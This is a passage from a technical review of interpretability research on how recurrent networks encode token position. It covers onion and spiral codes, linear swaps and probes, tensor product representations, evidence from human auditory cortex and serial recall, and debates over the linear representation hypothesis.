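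The paper's introduction describes the large networks' linear representations as "compatible with onion-based mechanisms". The results show that they are compatible with the onion edit. An exact onion code would make the single-token swap impossible, but that swap never fails at N = 1,024.

### Which results identify the code

Identifying an onion code at a given size requires a comparison network of the same size. The onion edit must work on the tested network and mostly fail on the comparison network, while linear swaps and a linear probe must show the opposite pattern. A probe that removes one token at a time must also recover the strings.

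Only the networks with N = 64 meet all these conditions, using the pair swap as the linear swap. At N = 48, the onion edit clearly separates the two kinds of network, but the linear swaps do not. The case against separate slots is strongest at N = 128, where the single-token scores are 0.01 and 1.00. The case for an onion is weaker there, because the pair swap works half the time and the onion edit also does well on slots.

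A stricter edit would help at the hidden-state sizes where the original edit cannot distinguish a magnitude code from slots. It would make all channels share one scale per position, instead of giving each channel its own, so it could only shrink or enlarge a fixed vector, which is all a pure magnitude code should need. Channels with different decay rates could then no longer combine to imitate a slot, however large the state.

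Csordás and colleagues do not report an edit that changes only magnitude, but *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* tests an equivalent one on a network that repeats words. With one free number per position, the edit changed the word correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the original onion formula and 77 per cent for an edit with a free scale in every channel at every position. On that network, most of what the onion formula achieves needs no change of direction, but the 13-point gain from the freer edit does. Running the magnitude-only edit on GRUs from N = 48 to N = 1,024 would show at which size magnitude alone stops being enough.

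## Does the same code appear in other networks and in the brain?

Csordás and colleagues expected other gated recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, to learn codes like the one in their small GRUs, but they tested only GRUs. In October 2026, Momeni and colleagues tested the onion hypothesis on English words, using the word-repeating LSTM from *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They found that later sounds do make smaller changes to the network's state. But a sound's direction also turns from one position to the next, and an edit that accounts for this turn works better than the onion edit.

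### A network that repeats English words

A phoneme is one of the distinct sounds that make up words. "Gum" and "mug" contain the same three phonemes, so a network that repeats both words has to store the order of the sounds as well as their identity. Momeni and colleagues used an existing network with a vocabulary of 42 phonemes. Its developers had trained networks on the 30,000 most frequent English words and chosen the smallest one that repeated every word perfectly. It also repeats 97 per cent of invented words that follow English sound patterns.

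One LSTM reads the word and a second one produces it, each with 128 units. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1. In a GRU, a single gate sets both how much old content to remove and how much new content to write. An LSTM has separate gates for the two, so it could in principle work exactly like the toy model, keeping the whole memory and adding each new item at a smaller scale.

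Momeni and colleagues joined the LSTM's hidden state $h$ and cell state $c$ into one state $z$ with 256 entries, then checked which half holds the code. In one comparison, editing the whole state produced the right word 90 per cent of the time, editing the cell state alone 89 per cent, and editing the hidden state alone 0 per cent. This makes sense because the LSTM recomputes $h$ from $c$ at every step, so $c$ is the longer-lasting memory.

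### Smaller steps in a turning direction

To isolate the contribution of one phoneme, Momeni and colleagues subtracted the state before the phoneme from the state after it:

$$\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$$

In a pure onion code, these differences would get shorter from position to position, while the same phoneme would keep the same direction. As predicted, the differences were longest at the first position and shrank after that. They stayed about the same length in three untrained networks of the same design, so training must have produced the decline.

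The second prediction failed. The same phoneme's differences pointed in similar directions at nearby positions, but the similarity fell with distance and approached zero for positions far apart. A phoneme near the end of a long word changes the state in a direction almost perpendicular to the change it makes at the start.

Neither measurement establishes how the final state stores the word. $\Delta z$ can shrink even when all the stored layers are equal in size. Take a GRU whose update gates are 1, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25, which makes the state a running average. If the four candidates are perpendicular and have length 1, the successive changes to the state have lengths 1, 0.71, 0.41 and 0.29, but every token ends up with a weight of 0.25. Each difference also includes any old content the network removed at that step, so part of the turn could come from the preceding phonemes. Later phonemes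 in English words are also easier to predict, which might lead a trained network to write less for them. Momeni and colleagues checked for predictability in their brain data but do not report doing so for the network.

They tackled the influence of the preceding phonemes by editing the final state.

### The spiral edit

Under the spiral hypothesis, a phoneme's position determines both its magnitude and how far its direction has turned. The spiral edit is the onion edit with a different formula for the positional scale. Momeni and colleagues start from a pure decay,

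$$s(p) = \mathrm{softplus}(g) \odot \sigma(\gamma)^p + b$$

in which softplus makes the starting size positive and $\sigma$ keeps the decay factor between 0 and 1. Every channel therefore falls steadily towards its own baseline $b$. They then group the 256 channels into 128 pairs and rotate each pair of scales by an angle that grows in proportion to the position:

$$\phi(p) = R(p)\,s(p), \qquad R_i(p) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\,\omega_i & -\sin p\,\omega_i \\ \sin p\,\omega_i & \cos p\,\omega_i \end{pmatrix}$$

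Suppose that two channels start with scales of 1 and 1, and that the pair halves in length and turns by 45 degrees at each position. A phoneme with the vector (1, 1) then adds the following amounts to the state:

| Position | First channel | Second channel | Length | Angle from first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0° |
| Second | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| Third | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 90° |

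A phoneme with a different vector would turn by a different amount, because the formula rotates the list of scales, not the phoneme's vector. In effect, the formula lets each channel's scale change sign as it fades, which a simple decay towards zero cannot do.

Momeni and colleagues changed one phoneme at a time and counted an edit as correct only if the frozen decoder then produced the whole target word. Most random replacements turn a real word into a pseudoword, a string of sounds that is not an English word. They also ran the edits in reverse, from pseudoword to real word, and between pairs of real words. For comparison they used distributed alignment search (DAS), the learned linear swap that failed on the small GRUs:

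| Edit | Real word to pseudoword | Pseudoword to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, single positions | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| DAS, pairs of positions | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

The two magnitude-based edits perform almost equally when both words are real, and the spiral edit is clearly better only when the target is a pseudoword. This is probably because the decoder was trained only on real words. If an edit leaves the state slightly wrong, the decoder may still output the nearest word it was trained on, which hides the error. Pseudowords were not in its training, so it can't correct errors in them this way.

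The same effect may explain why the single-position swap rises from 0 to 57 per cent. The rise could also reflect some real separation between positions, since directions that turn far enough no longer coincide. So the score of 0.000 is good evidence against nine or ten clean, perpendicular slots, but it is not good evidence that there is no linear separation.

Edits were also more successful when the target sounded more like English. The spiral edit scored 0.72 on unfiltered targets, 0.77 after the researchers removed targets containing a pair of adjacent phonemes that never occurs in the training words, and 0.87 after they removed those containing a triple that never occurs there. The network could produce all the targets, since it repeated them correctly when it read them in the ordinary way. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the statistics of English shape the positional code, but the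 result could equally reflect how the decoder handles imperfect states, with no difference in the code.

### Is the improvement due to rotation?

The spiral edit is more accurate than the onion edit even though it learns fewer scale parameters, 896 compared with 1,024. Adding the rotation to the pure decay raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62.

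Momeni and colleagues also fitted scales without assuming any formula. The best of these fits built the scales for all positions from eight shared patterns and scored 0.780, compared with 0.729 for the spiral edit in the same comparison. When plotted, the freely fitted scales also turned with position. This is the best evidence for a turn, because the fit did not require one.

They add that the rotation can't reflect the influence of neighbouring phonemes, since the edit receives only the position and the two phonemes it exchanges. This rules out effects specific to one word. But English words have typical beginnings and endings, so the neighbours' average influence may differ by position, and a scale fitted separately to each position could capture that difference.

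The size of the spiral edit's advantage depends on details of the fitting. When the phoneme vectors started from the network's own input vectors instead of the average $\Delta z$ for each phoneme, the spiral edit's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.81. That gain is as large as its lead over the onion edit in the pseudoword test, and the new accuracy is above the supposed ceiling of 0.780. With fixed phoneme vectors and only English-sounding targets, the lead almost disappeared. The spiral edit scored 0.770 and the onion edit 0.769.

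The shape of the decay is even less certain, because the edits give no reason to prefer an exponential to a straight line for this network. An edit in which each channel's scale followed a straight line scored 0.658, slightly better than the pure decay at 0.651 and the onion formula at 0.650.

Groups of channels that close one after another with some overlap, as they might in medium-sized GRUs, could also make a phoneme's direction turn with position, without anything like a rotation. The same phoneme would then have similar directions at neighbouring positions and perpendicular ones at distant positions. A plot of the LSTM's gates could help distinguish the two possibilities, but Momeni and colleagues do not report one. They also studied only one trained network, of one size and in one language, and they note that, given the GRU results, networks of other sizes would probably behave differently.

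### What the turn means for the 2024 result

The original onion edit can also change a token's direction, because it scales each channel separately. Suppose that over the first three positions, the scale is 1, 0.4, 0.16 in one channel and 1, 0.8, 0.64 in another. At the third position, a token with the vector (1, 1) adds (0.16, 0.64), which is 31 degrees away from its direction at the first position. The linear term in the formula can also change a scale's sign, which turns the token further. Momeni and colleagues mention this change in direction when they explain why an extra rotation does not help the onion formula.

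The edit's success on the small GRUs therefore shows that one vector per token, rescaled channel by channel, is enough to replace most tokens. It does not show that magnitude alone carries position, because the token's direction might also turn by an amount that the formula can reproduce.

The same objection applies to the control in the 2026 study. Momeni and colleagues describe the pure decay as a test of whether magnitude is sufficient, but it also has a separate rate in every channel. The rise from 0.64 to 0.72 is therefore the effect of adding rotation to a scale that can already drift.

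The drift may be small in the GRUs with N = 64, because their gates close gradually and together, which would give the channels similar rates. In the LSTM, an edit with a single free number per position also did almost as well as the onion formula, so treating channels separately helped little there. But neither observation measures the direction of a token in a GRU. The onion edit is also 10 points less accurate than the N = 64 networks themselves, which could be partly because the directions turn in a way its formula cannot capture. Computing the similarity between state changes for the same token at different positions, as Momeni and colleagues did for phonemes, would help show how far the directions turn.

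### Recordings from human auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in the superior temporal gyrus, a brain region that responds to speech sounds. Their data came from 20 patients who had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy monitoring and listened to 152 short sentences. Of the 108 electrodes in the region, 59 recorded responses to the sentences, and those 59 came from only nine patients.

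For each phoneme, the researchers averaged the strength of high-frequency activity (70 to 150 Hz) at each electrode, a proxy for how strongly nearby neurons are firing. This gave a list of 59 numbers per phoneme. They then subtracted the list for the preceding phoneme in the word to get an analogue of $\Delta z$. They left out the first phoneme of each word because it has no predecessor within the word. This excludes the position where the change should be largest under an onion code.

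Across 1,110 of these differences, length fell with position in the word, with a rank correlation of −0.38, so position accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in rank. The reported p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-38}$ is too small to take at face value because it assumes the differences are independent, when consecutive differences share a phoneme and all of them come from the same few patients.

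Predictability is unlikely to fully explain the decline, although less predictable phonemes are known to evoke larger responses. The researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to estimate how surprising each phoneme was given the earlier phonemes in the word, then split the data into four groups by how surprising the phonemes were. The decline appeared in all four groups, except for a rise at the fourth position in the most surprising group.

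Other properties of speech also vary with position, including loudness, stress and duration. Duration could matter because averaging over a longer phoneme reduces noise, and noise makes the difference between two lists larger. If phonemes near the end of a word tend to last longer, their differences would shrink even without a code for position. Momeni and colleagues do not report a control for duration.

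The first word of a sentence poses a separate problem, because the start of the sound evokes a strong response. The researchers say they excluded these words. But 1,110 is the 1,618 phonemes in the data minus one for each of the 508 words, so either the published totals already leave out the first words or the analysis included them.

The analogy with the network is also loose. The network's state accumulates the word, so subtracting the previous state removes most of what came before. But activity in auditory cortex rises and falls with the sound. If the response to each phoneme largely replaces the response to the previous one, the difference reflects the change from one sound to the next rather than a layer added to a memory.

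The result for direction was weaker. Differences for two consonants, or for two vowels, were slightly aligned, while those for a consonant and a vowel were close to perpendicular. Earlier studies had already shown that this region distinguishes consonants from vowels. The recordings do not contain enough repetitions of a single phoneme at several positions to test whether its direction changes with position. Momeni and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. They claim that a signal about position is available in the cortex, not that the brain uses it.

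### The strongest item first

Psychologists proposed a code much like the onion decades before the GRU experiments. In a serial recall task, people see or hear a list and repeat it in order, just as the networks do. *Serial Recall* (Hurlstone, 2023) describes one explanation, which is that people hold the items in a primacy gradient. The first item is the most active, and each later item is less active than the one before. To recall the list, a person produces the most active item and then suppresses it, which leaves the second item as the most active.

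Some of the evidence for this account comes from people's mistakes. In typical experiments with short lists, someone who hears A, B, C and wrongly says B first is about twice as likely to say A next as C. A primacy gradient predicts this, because A is still the strongest item once B has been suppressed. An older theory, in which each item triggers the next, predicts C. Experiments with longer lists of words and looser instructions have found the opposite pattern, with C more likely than A.

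Response times support the same conclusion. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored* cites experiments by Farrell and Lewandowsky in which people took longer over items that they reported too early than over items that they reported too late. In simulations, only one of four candidate mechanisms, a primacy gradient with suppression, matched these times. The paper also cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques copying shapes with a sequence of movements. These recordings concern planned movements and a different part of the brain, so they do not confirm the findings from auditory cortex.

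Peeling leaves a second copy of the same token in the memory, but if people suppress an item altogether, a second copy should be hard to recall. Hurlstone reports that people often struggle with the second of two identical items when other items separate them, though they tend to do better than usual when the two are close together. Human recall therefore resembles the onion code in producing the strongest item first, but it handles repeats differently.

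Many theories of serial recall combine the gradient with position marking. In these theories, a person links each item to an internal signal that changes gradually through the list, so neighbouring positions have similar signals. In some models, the links also weaken exponentially from the first item to the last. Momeni and colleagues compare their spiral to this combination, where the decay corresponds to the gradient and the turning direction corresponds to the position signal.

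One proposed explanation for why a gradient forms is that people encode an item more strongly the more it differs from what they already hold in memory, which would favour the first item. *Evidence Against Novelty-Gated Encoding in Serial Recall* tested three predictions of this idea, and all three failed.

### Linear recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers

Much simpler networks also combine decay and rotation. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) studies linear recurrent networks that must reproduce a stream of numbers after a delay of $k$ steps. Like the older networks that encode position by rotation alone, these networks multiply their whole state by a fixed matrix at every step before adding the new input. When the state has two dimensions, the best arrangement is a spiral, in which each step shrinks and rotates the old inputs. The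 shrinking lets old inputs fade as the endless stream continues, and the rotation keeps recent ones apart.

In this spiral the newest input is the strongest, which is the opposite order from an onion that a network reads forwards. Magnitude alone also does not determine an input's age, because the inputs are numbers of varying size. A large old input and a small recent one could leave traces of equal length, so their directions have to distinguish them.

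Peeling is generally difficult with continuous inputs, because it works by matching the memory to a fixed list of tokens. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), a recurrent network had to remember two points on a circle and output them in order after a delay. During the delay, its states formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with an independent loop for each item. At recall, the network compressed the item it did not need to output next. Here a difference in magnitude seems to have helped with output, without being the only thing that kept the two items apart in storage.

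State-space models, the newer recurrent designs that Csordás and colleagues had in mind, also apply linear updates to a state, so Sharma's networks are a simplified relative of them. If the update is fixed and old content always fades, the newest token will tend to be the strongest, which would suit repeating a string backwards. Designs whose updates depend on the input could weaken later tokens instead, much as a GRU does by closing its gates. Csordás and colleagues thought that onion representations could emerge in both state-space models and transformers, but tested neither. Attention makes it less necessary for a transformer to pack a whole sequence into one vector, but they thought such codes could emerge there because a large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in the comparatively small vector that it passes from layer to layer.

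## In what sense is the encoding non-linear?

The title of the 2024 paper describes the networks' representations as non-linear, but the toy onion code builds its memory by addition. An ideal onion code has linear encoding and non-linear decoding. The encoding is linear because the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token at each position, while the decoding is non-linear because a projection cannot read every position.

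Ordinary numbers work the same way. The number 353 is the sum of 300, 50 and 3, so building it from its digits is linear. Getting the 5 back requires dropping the 300 and rounding away the 3, which no linear formula can do.

### Linear to write, non-linear to read

A list $x$ of 270 zeros and ones can describe any string in the repeat task, with one entry for each token at each position. If $v_{t,j}$ is the vector that token $t$ adds at position $j$, linear encoding means

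$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} v_{i_j,\,j} = Vx$$

where the 270 vectors are the columns of $V$. In an ideal onion code, $v_{t,j} = s_j E[t]$. The nine columns for b are then b's vector multiplied by 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. They are all parallel, which is why no projection can isolate one position.

Because the columns are parallel, $V$ gives the same memory for 0.4 of a b at position 1 as for a whole b at position 2. The string is still recoverable because tokens come only in whole units, which rules out 0.4 of a b. Peeling relies on this when it picks one whole token at each step, and picking is non-linear.

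The onion edit tests the encoding. Whenever it changes b to d at position 3, it adds the same vector to the state, whatever the other tokens are. In a nine-token string, that vector has to work for about 656 billion combinations of the other eight tokens. The edit's score of 0.87 at N = 64 is therefore evidence that these networks write tokens nearly linearly. The linear probe recovered only 1 per cent of strings, which is evidence that reading is non-linear.

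### Fillers and roles

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, make it possible to state exactly when linear reading works. They describe a structure as a set of fillers bound to roles. In the repeat task the fillers are tokens and the roles are positions. Each token has a vector $f$ and each position has a vector $r$. Binding multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a matrix, and the representation is the sum of these matrices:

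$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{L} f_{i_j}\, r_j^{\top}$$

Reading position $k$, or unbinding it, requires a vector $u_k$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_k$ and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying by $u_k$ then removes all the other tokens:

$$H u_k = \sum_{j=1}^{L} f_{i_j}\,(r_j \cdot u_k) = f_{i_k}$$

Linear reading can work even when the roles are not at right angles. Suppose the roles for two positions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The string a, b then gives a matrix with a + b in its first column and b in its second. The unbinding vector (1, −1) subtracts the second column from the first and returns a, and the unbinding vector (0, 1) returns b.

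It works only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If $r_3$ were a weighted sum of $r_1$ and $r_2$, any vector whose dot product with both is 0 would also have a dot product of 0 with $r_3$, so $u_3$ could not exist. Nine linearly independent role vectors must each have at least nine entries.

In an ideal onion code, each role is a single number, the positional scale. If the first two positions have scales 1 and 0.4, linearly unbinding the second would require a number $u$ with $1 \times u = 0$ and $0.4 \times u = 1$, which is impossible. An onion code is therefore a tensor product representation whose roles have too few dimensions for linear unbinding.

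The onion edit's formula is looser than this ideal because each channel has its own scale. It binds a token to a position by multiplying the token's vector by the position's $N$ scales, channel by channel. At $N = 64$, the nine positions' lists of scales can be linearly independent, but all the products share the same 64 channels. If the token vectors span $d$ dimensions, keeping nine positions fully separate takes $9d$ dimensions, so $d$ can be at most seven. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether linear reading is possible, and the probe is needed.

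### Networks that copied digits in 2018

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, had already studied GRUs that copy sequences. One GRU read a string of up to six digits and a second one reproduced it, in the same order or reversed. Both had a hidden size of 60. They trained a separate model to imitate the first network's final state using only a sum of filler-role bindings and a linear map. They then passed the imitated state to the second network, whose weights were frozen, and counted how often it still produced the correct string.

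They repeated this with several guesses about what the roles were. The table gives the average accuracy over five networks for each task:

| Role of each digit | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Position counted from the start | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Position counted from the end | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Both counts together | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The digits on either side | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| The same role for every digit | 0.00 | 0.00 |

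With the right roles, a plain sum can replace the whole reading network almost without error. This is strong evidence that the encoding is linear, but it doesn't show that the decoding is, because a sum with single-number roles could reproduce an onion code just as well.

McCoy and colleagues ran a further test that does bear on decoding, in which they varied the number of entries in each role vector for a reversing network. Accuracy was 0.99 with six entries, one for each possible position, and fell to 0.67 with five, 0.14 with three and 0.001 with one. Fillers had more entries whenever roles had fewer, so a shortage of filler entries can't explain the drop. A pure magnitude code would have needed only one entry per role, so this network did not use such a code. McCoy and colleagues do not report the same test for a copying network.

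The 2018 study's results do not conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues, although its hidden size of 60 lies between the two sizes at which they found onion codes. The second network in the 2018 study never received its own outputs as inputs, so it could not use them to peel. The task was also smaller, since ten digits at six positions make 60 combinations, the same as the number of dimensions available, whereas the repeat task has 270. Csordás and colleagues' padding-only networks also lacked feedback, and at N = 64 most of what they stored was linearly readable.

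The two studies also agree that the decoder matters. McCoy and colleagues combined three kinds of encoder with three kinds of decoder and found that the decoder largely determined which roles fitted. In the 2024 study, changing the decoder's input was enough to change the code at N = 64.

### A wider gap between writing and reading

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied a similar method to larger recurrent networks with a hidden size of 256. These copied or reversed strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Imitations built from filler-role bindings produced the correct string more than 99.8 per cent of the time in every network. Yet linear probes could not read every token from the GRUs and LSTMs. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the probes identified at each position:

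| Network and task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, copying | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

In all four networks, the probes decode the first output token without error. They generally do worse on later outputs, although the LSTM that copies is an exception at the last position. Age does not explain this pattern, because the first output is the oldest token in copying and the newest in reversing. An onion code would produce it, since the next output token is always the strongest and partly hides the rest. Some layering is therefore plausible in these networks, but the evidence is only suggestive because Zhang and McCoy report one network for each combination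 of architecture and task and trained the probes for only five passes through the data.

The role vectors had 64 entries for nine roles, counting special tokens, so the roles could easily be independent. Independent roles guarantee that the tokens can be read linearly from the full sum of bindings. But each binding is a matrix of 4,096 numbers, and a linear map compresses their sum into the 256 numbers of the GRU's hidden state. The probes can still fail because different sums can produce the same hidden state.

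Zhang and McCoy say that tensor product representations can capture structures such as the one Csordás and colleagues describe. This is true of encoding by definition, since an onion code is a sum of scaled token vectors. It is true of decoding only if the roles remain independent in the hidden state, and in an ideal onion code they do not. Zhang and McCoy did not test their method on the small networks from 2024.

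### Which linear representation hypothesis?

The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, so an onion code in one network cannot contradict it. The slots in the networks with N = 1,024 support the weak form.

Csordás and colleagues offer the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form, which covers all concepts. They treat the token at each position as a concept and require each position to have its own linear subspace, so that an experimenter can read or change that token independently. The networks with N = 64 don't meet this requirement.

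In Zhang and McCoy's version of the hypothesis, each concept has a vector and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. An ideal onion code satisfies this if "b at position 3" counts as a concept, because its vector is 0.16 times b's. They object that treating such pairs as concepts produces a very large number of them and hides the relations between them. This objection concerns how useful the description is, and the sum is still exact.

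So the same code contradicts some versions of the hypothesis and satisfies others:

| Claim | Does an ideal onion code contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Networks encode some concepts linearly | No |
| The hidden state is a sum of one vector per concept | No |
| Each concept has only one dimension | No |
| A projection can isolate every concept | Yes, if the concepts are positions |
| Linear encodings are sufficient to analyse any network | Yes, if the analysis has to isolate each position |

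The third claim failed for a different reason. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) showed that some features need several dimensions. For example, a feature could place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The published version of the paper has "one-dimensionally linear" in its title, a narrower claim that leaves room for linear subspaces of several dimensions. An onion code is nearly the opposite of such a feature because it puts several positions into one dimension, though Zhang and McCoy cite the two together as evidence against one-dimensional features.

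Olah (2024) argued in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* that representing features as directions matters more than limiting each feature to one dimension. Csordás and colleagues quote his warning that if representations are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board", even for how to think about a network's weights.

A linear function preserves both addition and scaling. An onion code preserves addition, because the memory of several tokens is the sum of their layers, but it treats scaling unusually. Scaling up a feature's vector usually means that the feature is more strongly present, whereas in an onion code a longer vector means an earlier position. This has limited consequences for the weights, at least in the toy model, where the output layer still has a direction for each token and scores the state along it. However, the direction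 alone no longer shows where in the string the token belongs.

### Asking where each token is

Whether the encoding counts as non-linear also depends on which variables one looks for. Csordás and colleagues looked for the token at each position. One could instead look for the positions at which each token occurs, and an ideal onion code stores those positions in linear subspaces.

In the toy memory of b, a, b, c, the amount of b is 1.16. With γ = 0.4, no other set of positions gives this total, so b must be at positions 1 and 3. If the 30 token vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can read each token's amount without peeling. Working out the positions from the amount is still a non-linear step. But a linear swap only has to isolate the subspace that holds a variable, however the values are arranged inside it.

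This suggests a swap that should work on an onion code. If the base is a, b, c, d and the source is e, c, b, f, copying the amounts of b and c from the source into the base gives a memory with 1 of a, 0.4 of c, 0.16 of b and 0.064 of d. This is the memory of a, c, b, d. Csordás and colleagues do not report searching for such subspaces. If the swap succeeded at N = 64, those networks would be a counterexample only for variables defined by position. But it could fail on a real onion-like code if each token's direction changes too much between positions.

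### Could a flexible map find any code?

Researchers who allow non-linear codes risk finding them everywhere. Csordás and colleagues point out that the theory of interchange interventions permits any reversible function of the hidden state, linear or not.

Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted functions of this kind can match any network to any algorithm, under certain assumptions. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every output is reachable from each layer. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons to represent the algorithm's steps in order. The matching function uses complete knowledge of the hidden states and of the network's response to them, which they compare to extreme overfitting.

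In practice, such maps can succeed even when the network does not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues studied a task in which a language model must work out which of two named people receives something. They matched an algorithm for this task to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, even though these models never learned the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model had learned the task, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced.

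The onion edit has much less freedom than Sutter and colleagues' maps, which can respond to every detail of a state. It adds a vector that depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, regardless of the rest of the string. Its low score on the padding-only networks at N = 64 showed that it cannot fit every memory of the same size.

The objection applies more strongly to the full feature map that Csordás and colleagues build around the edit. The map includes a trained probe with a non-linear classifier, and this probe also decodes the padding-only networks almost perfectly. At larger sizes, even the edit is much weaker evidence, because it also works on slots.

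Sutter and colleagues suggest another way to tell a real explanation from a flexible fit, by checking whether it carries over to new cases. A map they trained on one set of names failed on another. An experimenter could test the onion edit similarly by leaving out every example that involves b at position 3, fitting the edit to the rest, and then using it to put b there. The formula predicts the vector for this unseen pair, since b's vector comes from the other positions and the scale for position 3 comes from the other tokens. Zhang and McCoy held out filler-role pairs in this way in an exploratory experiment and report that their approximations carried over. Csordás and colleagues tested their edit on new strings but do not report holding out particular tokens at particular positions.
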